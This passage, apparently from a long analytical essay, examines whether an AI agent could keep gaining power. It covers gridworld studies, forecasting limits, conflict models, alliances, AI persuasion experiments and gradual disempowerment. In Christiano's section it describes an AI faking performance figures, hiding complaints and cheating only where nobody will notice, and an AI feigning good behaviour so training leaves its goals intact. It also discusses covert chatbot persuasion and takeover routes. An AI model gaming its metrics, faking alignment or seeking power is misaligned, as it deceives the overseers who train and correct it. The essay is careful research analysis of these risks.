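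For a short-sighted agent in the maze, POWER was about equally high at all the junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. For a far-sighted agent, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the center, from which the agent could reach everything else fairly quickly. If real environments are similar, a far-sighted agent could gain a lot from a few well-connected positions, such as control of a payment system, without mastering everything around them.

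*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) then put two agents in the maze, one representing a human and the other an AI. The human learned first, as if alone. The AI then learned the best response to the human's fixed behavior. Their goals were unrelated, but positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The table shows the correlation between their POWER across all pairs of positions, where −1 would mean that one agent always lost POWER when the other gained it.

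| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

A rule that the agents couldn't share a cell made the environment more complicated. The conflict became weaker for short-sighted agents, since both did better by keeping out of each other's way, but stronger for far-sighted agents, because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI had its highest POWER in positions that let it do this. The effect appeared quite suddenly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

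These experiments are better evidence about where power lies than about how hard it is to get. The mazes were small enough to calculate the best behavior, and the AI knew everything relevant about the human. Each pair of positions also had its own random reward, so whenever one agent moved, the rewards available to the other changed completely. People's goals rarely depend that much on where someone else is. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as a set of examples, not a systematic study.

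### Making the environment simpler

An agent can also make its surroundings easier to control, as people often do. A paved road makes travel less dependent on the weather, a factory keeps out most of what could interrupt a delicate process, and standard screw sizes let one tool fit millions of machines.

In *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge and Polani (2013) tested whether an agent would do something similar if it tried only to increase its empowerment. They put it in a simulated world three blocks wide, three deep and ten high, partly filled with earth. The agent had 12 actions, including moving, picking up a block, putting it down and destroying it. Before each action, it estimated how many different places it could reach in 15 further actions. There are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences of 15 actions, so it sampled only 10,000 at random.

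After about 100 actions, the agent had built something like a staircase, which let it reach the upper part of the world. When blocks filled the world, it dug tunnels instead. An agent that acted at random left the earth almost unchanged. Salge and Polani pointed out that a similar agent that took the builder's place would benefit from the same staircase. Unlike moving to a better position, reshaping the environment produces an improvement that lasts after the agent has left.

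The agent had an accurate model of a very simple world, and nobody interfered with its staircase. Real agents often have to discover what they can change. Salge and colleagues noted that an agent that hasn't explored a place enough may avoid it because its actions there seem to have random effects. The agent could then miss an opportunity to gain control.

For the shop, simplifying could mean getting all eight suppliers to use the same ordering system. If the agent can then handle each kind of fault the same way at every supplier, the 64 problems become eight, and its eight responses could be enough. But a bug in the shared system would then affect every supplier at once.

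A small shop probably couldn't persuade its suppliers to change their systems, but a customer that buys half of everything they make might. Power can therefore make the environment simpler, which makes it easier to gain more power.

### When complexity limits the loop and when it feeds it

By Ashby's count, an agent's control depends on how the numbers of problems and responses change as it expands. Suppose the shop starts with 64 problems and eight responses, and each expansion normally doubles the number of problems. The table gives the smallest possible number of different results, again assuming that no response works equally well for two problems.

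| Expansions | Responses double each time | Eight more responses each time | Eight more responses each time, and standards keep the problems at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 26 | 2 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 1 |

In the third column, complexity limits the loop because expansion eventually brings problems faster than the agent can learn to handle them. In the last column, the agent uses its growing influence to keep its surroundings simple, and its control improves with every expansion. New surroundings can also strengthen the loop directly by containing things the agent can observe and change, like the box on the grid.

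An agent that works mainly with software may be closer to the last column, since many programs already share standard formats and report clearly what each action did. Dealing with people is probably closer to the third column, because every new employee, landlord or official has their own circumstances, most of which the agent can't see. Even if the agent offers them all the same contract, some may refuse to sign it.

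## How far does unpredictability limit long plans?

An agent with a good model of its environment can still be unable to predict far ahead. The shop agent may know how cookware fashions usually spread, but one popular video next month could change what people buy.

### Why better data buys so little time

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two situations that look identical today can turn out very differently. Say the agent's picture of the present has an error of e₀, and errors double every *d* days. After *t* days, the error is

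e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some limit E, at which a simple baseline would do as well. The prediction horizon is therefore

T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

Suppose the agent's estimate of demand for a pan is 1 percent off, the error doubles every week, and a forecast that is 64 percent off is no better than last year's average. The error reaches 64 percent after six doublings, so the forecast horizon is six weeks. Data ten times as accurate would add only 3.3 weeks.

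| Improvement in the starting data | Extra time if errors double every day | Extra time if errors double every five days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 days | 17 days |
| 1,000 times | 10 days | 50 days |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 days | 100 days |

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, used this logarithmic return to argue that even unlimited intelligence could not predict everything. Some error always remains, because instruments have finite precision and quantum effects add uncertainty. They also noted that weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly, and guessed that this is because exponentially more computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem.

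The formula may even overstate how far better data extends the horizon, because it assumes that small errors grow at the same rate as large ones. In the atmosphere, errors at small scales grow faster. Suppose halving the starting error adds four days to the horizon, halving it again adds two, then one, and so on. The total gain never exceeds eight days, no matter how accurate the data is.

Averages are often predictable even in chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast rain for a particular day next July, but past Julys are a good guide to how many wet days to expect. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably.

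### Can a better model extend the weather horizon?

Meteorologists have tried for decades to estimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) collects earlier estimates and adds a much longer one.

| Method | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating from errors that doubled every five days in an early model (1966) | About 2 weeks |
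| Assuming starting errors ten times smaller than today's | About 15 days |
| Comparing a detailed model with a slightly altered copy of itself | 17 days in middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Averaging many forecasts | About 23 days |
| Choosing the best starting conditions in hindsight | 33 days |

The last figure comes from GraphCast, a machine-learning model. *GraphCast* (2022) reported that the model can forecast ten days of global weather in under a minute, and that it beat the most accurate conventional single forecasts on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. Vonich and Hakim ran it for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They used the weather that followed to work backward to the starting conditions that would have predicted it best. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, which used 32 days of later weather, kept some skill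 for 33 days.

The starting conditions contained only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as the weather they had to reproduce, so GraphCast wasn't just storing the answer. But nobody can use the method in advance, because it requires the following month's weather data. The GraphCast version tested also leaves out small-scale weather, where errors grow fastest.

Some of the improvement came from making up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, on day four. In a November follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions and got a similar improvement. They then kept changes to the starting conditions only if both models' forecasts got better.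 This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 percent to 10 percent.

So the old two-week limit now looks less certain, at least for large weather systems. An agent planning ahead would still have to find those starting conditions before the weather happens, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether that is possible.

### An argument that long-range planners have no great advantage

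In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman applied the same idea to business and politics in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They argued roughly as follows.

1. Events that involve many people over long periods are chaotic, at least in the loose sense that small differences matter a great deal. Beyond some horizon, nobody predicts them better than a simple rule of thumb does.
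2. Extra skill at processing information therefore brings smaller and smaller returns as goals become more distant.
3. AI will have its largest advantage in short-term work, which people can judge as soon as it is finished. Examples are a bridge design or a piece of software.
4. People can use short-term AI without giving it any long-term goals.
5. An AI with long-term goals would have to compete against people who have short-term AI, and its skill at planning wouldn't give it a decisive advantage.

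Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run by an AI and the other by a person with AI engineers and advisers. An adviser could recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will win market share. The AI-run company would have a large advantage only if the best strategies were too complicated to explain, like a chess sacrifice that helps only after a long series of moves. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work in an unpredictable world.

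They also argued that AI is hard to train for distant goals. If each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 35 percent of attempts get through ten steps, but only about 0.003 percent get through a hundred. An AI that learns only from final success would have almost no successes to learn from on the longer task.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference from smaller returns to no decisive advantage, because a small gain in foresight can matter a lot when it crosses a threshold such as a supplier's delivery time. In the demand example, data ten times as accurate extended the horizon from six weeks to just over nine. If the pan factory takes eight weeks to deliver, a shop with the longer horizon can order in time for a craze that its rivals will see too late.

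### Do leaders need exceptional test scores?

To support the second premise, Barak and Edelman cited Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The scores are consistent with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
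| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Leaders scored lower than doctors, though many earned more. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

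But a job that needs many talents will select people who are only moderately high on each. Suppose leadership depends equally on 16 unrelated traits, one of which is the test score, and the best 0.1 percent of people overall become leaders. They would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in overall ability but only 3.37 / √16 ≈ 0.84 above it in test score, even though the test score matters as much as any other trait. The figure for the heads of large companies is almost exactly the same.

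The example partly supports Barak and Edelman, since the test score would be only one-sixteenth of what makes a leader. But the table shows chief executives' scores rising with the size of their companies, which is some evidence against the claim that cleverness matters less in larger and longer-range decisions. The data also describe who gets these jobs, not how well they do them, and we can't infer from them what an ability far beyond the human range would achieve.

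### What has changed since 2022

Some of Barak and Edelman's claims about AI are out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Companies now use it to train their leading models to reason, write code and use tools. They also wrote that AI could not yet replace software engineers, but it now does much of the coding at leading AI companies.

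Training on longer tasks has proved easier than the dead-end calculation suggests, partly because developers can reward progress along the way. Leading models can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023. Barak and Edelman's point that checking an answer is easier than finding it has held up well, at least in mathematics. It is still unclear whether an AI can carry out a strategy over several years.

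### Does AI forecast better than experts?

If there is a limit to how far ahead world events can be predicted, and intelligence can't extend it much, AI should eventually stop getting better at forecasting them. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the table, zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

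| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reported that the professionals' latest lead was far too small to rule out chance, though four of the ten still beat every individual bot.

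Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual, one-off events.

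Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute had collected the human forecasts in 2024 and was comparing them with AI systems that kept improving. The institute acknowledged that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall.

Another problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying that price. None reliably beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters. A high score on these questions may therefore mainly reflect a system's ability to avoid unhelpful changes to the price.

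All these results concern fairly short forecasts.

| Length of forecast | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 days | GraphCast and conventional weather forecasts | GraphCast better on 90% of measures |
| Less than three months | Cassi AI's May 2026 system and superforecasters | About level, using human forecasts from 2024 |
| Up to about five months | Metaculus bots and professionals, spring 2026 | People slightly ahead, but within the range of chance |
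| Several years | None of these tests | Unknown |

AI and people forecast about equally well over a few months, which has two possible explanations. AI may be about to overtake people, as it did in chess, or both may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If AI keeps improving at other tasks while its forecasting scores level off near the human ones, the second explanation will look more likely. The comparison doesn't cover forecasts several years ahead, where Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage to be smallest.

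Planning also requires a skill that ordinary forecasting questions don't test. The shop agent has to predict what will happen *if* it cuts its prices, and whether the price cut would be the cause. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts there think it has improved but is still behind top superforecasters.

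The institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play again, which nobody can do with a real economy.

Forecasters can also all make the same mistake. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, according to Alexander, but it solved one within months.

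### Do growing resources escape the horizon?

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Many chaotic systems stay within fixed limits, and the probability of each state eventually settles to a value that doesn't depend on where the system started. Weather behaves roughly like this, but wealth and technology have grown for a long time without settling and are still far from any physical limit. Kosoy argued that this leaves plenty of room for an AI to plan better than people do.

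Suppose the shop agent's decisions make it grow slightly faster than a rival on average, while luck raises or lowers each one's growth every year. If each year's luck is independent, then after 25 years the agent's advantage is 25 times as large as after one year, but the typical effect of luck is only five times as large (measuring both on a logarithmic scale, because growth compounds). The agent would probably end up ahead without predicting what would happen in any particular year.

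Barak replied that we can split the future into a trend and a chaotic part. The trend may keep growing, but a fairly simple rule describes it best. The chaotic part amounts to noise in the long run. Complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so simple rules should do better over long periods.

Suppose the agent gets each fact about its market wrong 10 percent of the time. A decision that depends on one fact is right 90 percent of the time. If the right decision flips whenever any one of ten facts changes, the agent gets it right only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

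Kosoy wanted a more rigorous version of this claim before accepting it, and pointed out that processes run at many speeds and influence each other. When a fast process settles, the result helps determine how a slower one develops. Nobody can predict which customers will visit a shop today, but their average number determines how large a warehouse the shop needs next year. A planner can start from the slow process and work back to what the fast ones must do.

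Barak didn't return to this point in the next reply, but defended using short-term AI against hackers and suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if progress on short-term measures can't explain it. Kosoy partly accepted this definition and proposed a more mathematical version, and the exchange ended there. Neither had shown whether the best way to grow is simple. If it amounts to "reinvest the profits and avoid large debts", people can follow it as well as an AI can. If it requires thousands of small judgments a day, an AI could do much better than people even though it can't predict the distant future any better than they can.

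### Can short-term AI be dangerous?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that AI would probably have its largest advantage in short-term, well-defined work, but didn't think this made AI safe. If a company rewards an AI for writing software that looks good in its first hour of use, the AI could learn to write good software, or to hide complaints and fake the performance figures.

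The company might discover the trick a month later and train the AI not to repeat it. The AI could then learn to stop cheating, or to cheat only in ways that nobody will notice later. In the second case, the company has unintentionally trained an AI to care about the distant future. Such an AI might be no better than people at long-range planning, but it could use its short-term skills to avoid being caught. Christiano guessed there was a 40 percent chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

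Christiano described a second route, in which an AI happens to develop some long-term goal during training and then behaves well so that training won't change the goal. He put the chance of this becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes at about 25 percent.

Barak suggested dividing the work among separate AI systems. One would write the code, another would earn rewards for finding its bugs, and managers would judge each change by a simple measure, such as how fast the website loads. Christiano thought this might work for a while but compared it to people with no technical knowledge settling an argument between senior engineers who care only about looking good today. The inflated results in Epoch AI's research test are a mild example of gaming a short-term measure.

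An agent can also gain power recursively without a long plan. It can take whatever next step increases its power, reassess its position, and choose again.

### Steering instead of predicting

A reader commenting on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that people deal with weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. A good pinball player similarly keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, instead of calculating its path in advance.

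An agent can gain a great deal by correcting its plan along the way. Suppose errors double every day, and each correction removes all error except that in the agent's latest measurement. The table gives the error just before any correction due that day, as a multiple of the measurement error.

| Day | Plan fixed at the start | Correction every five days | Correction every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 2 |
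| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 2 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 32 | 2 |

A fixed plan fails as soon as it passes the prediction horizon, but an agent that corrects its plan daily can continue indefinitely, even if it never learns to predict further ahead.

Another reader argued that chaos can even help, because a tiny push at the right moment has large effects later. A third replied that an agent can control a system only as far as it can predict it. Both are partly right, because to choose today's correction, the agent has to predict the correction's effects by tomorrow but not what will happen next year.

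Corrections also have to be large enough. Suppose an error doubles each day and the agent can then remove at most one unit of it. An error of 0.9 grows to 1.8, falls to 0.8, and disappears within a few days. An error of 1.1 grows to 2.2, falls only to 1.2, and gets larger every day after that. An agent can therefore manage with little power if it reacts early, but may have already lost control if it reacts late.

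Delays cause the same problem. If the agent's information is ten days old, the error has grown 1,024-fold by the time it responds. The agent also can't correct irreversible steps, and a plan that requires a year of secrecy may prevent it from checking its progress. One reader added that other agents with faster feedback could counteract its small interventions, or act at random so that it can't anticipate them.

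Correcting errors helps even without chaos. If a plan has 20 steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time, all 20 succeed only 12 percent of the time. If the agent notices each failure and can retry that step once, with an independent 90 percent chance of success, the whole plan succeeds 82 percent of the time. Plans with many steps are therefore most fragile when failed steps can't be retried.

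### Why uncertainty can make power more attractive

An agent that plans to adjust as it goes needs resources that will be useful whatever happens. Suppose the shop agent expects a craze for either cast-iron or steel pans. It could order one kind now, and make $1,000 if it guesses right or lose $400 if it guesses wrong. Or it could keep its money until the craze begins, pay extra for fast delivery, and make $800 either way.

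| Chance that the agent's guess is right | Expected profit from ordering now | Profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $300 | $800 |
| 70% | $580 | $800 |
| 90% | $860 | $800 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $800 |

Waiting is better unless the agent is at least 86 percent sure. The less it can predict, the more the money is worth to it compared with a warehouse full of one kind of pan. Computing power, good credit and staff who can do many jobs are useful in the same way. Unpredictability can therefore weaken elaborate long-term plans while strengthening the incentive to gather resources that serve many purposes. That incentive is the part of the argument that instrumental convergence describes.

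This holds only if the agent learns what it needs to know in time to act. If it paid the extra $200 for fast delivery but still had to guess between the two kinds of pan, it would expect to make only $100, less than if it had ordered at once. Keeping options open also has a cost, since money held in reserve isn't earning anything in the business.

Uncertainty does not always give the agent a reason to gather resources early. If a server can be rented on any day, a patient agent can wait until it needs one, as Turner and colleagues' result on reversible moves implies. The agent has much more reason to get the server now if the supply might run out or the owner might later refuse to rent to it.

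## What happens when people and rival agents respond?

Unlike the weather, people and rival agents may respond to an AI's success. A server's owner might refuse to rent it to the shop agent because the shop had a good year. If the agent takes a third of the local trade, its competitors may copy its methods, join forces or complain to a regulator. Some suppliers may instead side with the agent because it is winning.

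An agent whose power grows by a fixed percentage levels off only if opposition rises faster than its gains. Suppose an agent gains 10 percent a month but loses 0.01 × P² a month to opposition, where P is its power. The loss grows with the square of P because a more powerful agent worries more people and gives each of them more reason to act. At a power of 1, the agent gains 0.1 a month and loses 0.01. At a power of 10, it gains 1 and loses 1, so it stops growing. A steady percentage loss, such as spending on rent and repairs, would only slow it down.

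People can also respond to power that an agent doesn't have yet. Jedlička (2026) points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people act on how they interpret a situation, whether or not they are right. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Similarly, an AI could meet strong resistance while it is still weak, or win supporters because they expect it to succeed.

### Why weaker sides often fight harder

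The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, asked why the strong don't simply keep getting stronger. In Hirshleifer's model, two sides each divide their resources between producing and fighting. "Fighting" can mean anything that changes who gets the output without adding to it, such as a lawsuit, or advertising that only takes customers from a rival. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the first side's share of it is

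p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts. In *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022), *m* measures how decisive the conflict is, meaning how strongly a lead in effort affects the shares. A side that fights twice as hard as its opponent gets two-thirds of the pool if *m* = 1 and eight-ninths if *m* = 3.

In *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, Caruso solves the case where *m* = 1 and each unit of productive effort adds one unit to the pool. Each side chooses the fighting effort that gives it the highest income, given what the other side does. If neither has more than three times the other's resources, each spends a quarter of their combined resources on fighting, and their incomes are equal. The table applies the model to the shop agent and a smaller rival, in dollars a week.

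| Agent's resources | Rival's resources | Agent spends on fighting | Rival spends on fighting | Agent's income | Rival's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 24,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |

The rival spends a larger share of its resources on fighting than the agent does, because a dollar taken out of production barely shrinks the pool and gets the rival a larger share of everything the agent makes. In the last two rows, the rival has put all its money into fighting, so the agent pulls ahead in income. But even with 24 times the rival's resources, the agent gets only 4 times the rival's income.

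The paradox fails when conflict is decisive enough. If the agent has $8,000 and the rival $1,000, the agent's income is twice the rival's at *m* = 1, about 4.5 times at *m* = 2, eight times at *m* = 3 and about 12 times at *m* = 4. Because the agent starts with eight times the rival's resources, it increases its relative lead only if *m* is above 3. A price war that only one shop survives is closer to that case than a contest for customers who can split their orders.

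Suppose the agent is also better at fighting, so that each dollar it spends fighting has as much effect as four of the rival's. If the agent has $5,000, the rival has $3,000 and *m* = 1, the rival responds by spending twice as much on fighting as the agent does. The agent then gets two-thirds of the pool, so a fourfold advantage in skill gives it twice the rival's income.

Hirshleifer's two sides fight only once, so the winner can't use its winnings in the next fight, which is the part that matters most for a loop. *Ruling the Roost*, an experiment in which people competed for "chickens", comes closer. When the rules allowed patronage (rewarding followers for their support), the top player of six won almost half the chickens on average and the bottom player won 2 percent. Without patronage, the top player won 20 percent and the bottom player 13 percent, and winning a chicken made later wins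 less likely. Whether a loop formed therefore depended on whether the rules allowed patronage. Even with patronage, the outcome was less unequal than the theory predicted.

### Alliances and the fear of being next

When there are three or more sides, the weaker ones can combine, which Gans's model didn't allow. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) studies "pillage games", in which any group can take the wealth of any less powerful group, without losing anything or risking failure. Because wealth can be a source of power, each theft may change who can rob whom next.

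Suppose a group's power is its total wealth, and three shops have $500, $250 and $250. The agent runs the largest shop and could rob either of the others. If it robbed the second, it would have $750 and could then rob the third. If the third shop foresees this, it sides with the second. Together they have $500, so the agent is no longer stronger and nobody gets robbed. If the third shop considers only the first theft, which doesn't take its money, it stays out and later loses its own $250.

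Small differences in wealth can upset this balance. If the agent has $510 and two rival shops have $245 each, the agent is stronger than both together and can take all their money. If the agent has $400 and the rivals have $300 each, they can rob it together and end up with $500 each, after which neither can rob the other.

Foresight can also restrain a strong alliance. Say the shops have $400, $350 and $250, and the two largest plan to rob the smallest. If they end up with $550 and $450, the richer one can rob its partner next. Both are safe only if they finish with $500 each.

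Jordan uses the term "stable set" for a collection of ways to divide the wealth that hold up against such threats, and proves that every stable set is finite. When wealth is power, a stable set includes the division in which one player owns everything, because nobody else has the power to take anything back. An alliance that forms too late may therefore be unable to recover any of the wealth.

How strong a rich AI would be depends on whether power comes from wealth or from numbers. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015) analyzes a game in which the larger group wins and wealth only breaks ties. Two people with $5 each could then rob an agent with $990. A rich AI would be weak in this game unless each of its copies counted as a member of its group.

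Pillage games also leave out the time and effort it takes to organize a real alliance. The agent could promise the third shop's owner that the shop will be safe, and the owner has to decide whether to believe the promise.

### Can AI talk people out of resisting?

A very persuasive agent could recruit allies and stop opponents from uniting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people in 18,978 written conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the change in points, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

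| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours before the first round, and could win £1,000. Their coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

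Most of the AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, so people weren't screening out the false ones.

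In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. An agent that relied on persuasion would therefore have to persuade people repeatedly to keep its influence.

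These participants had agreed to a long conversation, which people rarely do in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

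| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The first group's change in support for the payment was too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbot had few openings and brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, its arguments had reached just a third of the group. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40 percent of the group still never saw an argument. More exposure might not have changed views much. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more than the others' did.

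Some users also noticed: they rated their chatbot as slightly more biased than people with the normal chatbot rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company or an agent that pushed harder would probably have more effect but be easier to catch. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and special training might have made it more persuasive.

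Together the two studies suggest that an AI's reach limits it more than its skill does. That is reassuring about secret attempts to change a whole country's views, but less so about the shop agent, which may need to convince only one landlord, who has to talk to prospective tenants anyway. However, the landlord would have money at stake and good reason to be suspicious, and neither study tested people in that position.

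### What if AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them?

People can also respond by closing off an agent's access. In software, that means fixing flaws before anyone exploits them, which gets harder if AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them.

Suppose researchers find 2,500 software flaws one year and, with AI's help, 5,000 the next, but maintainers can repair only 200 each year. The share they repair falls from 8 percent to 4 percent. If attackers exploit 1 percent of the flaws in both years, the number they exploit rises from 25 to 50.

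A patch protects everyone who installs it, so finding flaws helps defenders in the long run. Until then, the same AI abilities help whoever acts first, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

### Handing over power because it pays

People are likely to resist only if they see an AI's gains as their own loss, and often they will see a profit instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control in this way even if no AI tried to take it. Companies, governments and cultures have had to serve people reasonably well because they needed people to work, fight, vote and create. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, that need disappears.

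The process would start with ordinary competition. Suppose two shop owners each make $1,000 a week while running their own shops. If only one puts an AI in charge, that owner makes $1,400 and the other makes $600. If both do, they each make $1,000 again. Handing control to an AI therefore earns an owner an extra $400 a week, whatever the other does. Unless the owners value control at more than that, both hand it over and end up with the same profits as before and less control. A rule requiring both to keep running their own shops would have prevented this without reducing either owner's profits.

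This pressure can begin without fully independent AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work will drift away from those values.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the losses then reinforce each other, much as complementary levers do. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labor has less reason to listen to them. It may let AI systems draft its laws and advise its politicians, and those laws can open more of the economy to AI. As AI produces more of what people read and watch, handing over the next decision can come to seem normal or even admirable.

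In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that this would leave *everyone* powerless. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and machines, and their AIs could invest for them. If AIs earned money, governments could tax it. AI might produce most of the culture, but the people with money would still choose what to buy. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a small number of people, unless the AIs work against their owners. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that a world in which AI does what its users want and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

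But ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and people without wages can't earn back what they lose. Owners can also keep a title but lose the control that came with it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. The leaders in Davidson's scenario might also disagree about how to share the benefits of a deal, or prefer to be rich now and let an AI take over later.

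Jedlička makes a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that speeds the process up but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. The society they describe slides toward disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually behaved. English kings, for example, lost their power openly, through civil war and revolution. Jedlička quotes the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to go through. Each shop owner could also refuse, but would lose $400 a week unless the other refused too.

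Davidson also argues that handing decisions to a trustworthy AI could be good for people, since it might make better ones. Whether the AI itself gains power depends a lot on whether people can take those decisions back. An agent that runs a shop but can be dismissed tomorrow has much less power of its own than one whose owner has forgotten how to run the shop.

### Will the response come in time?

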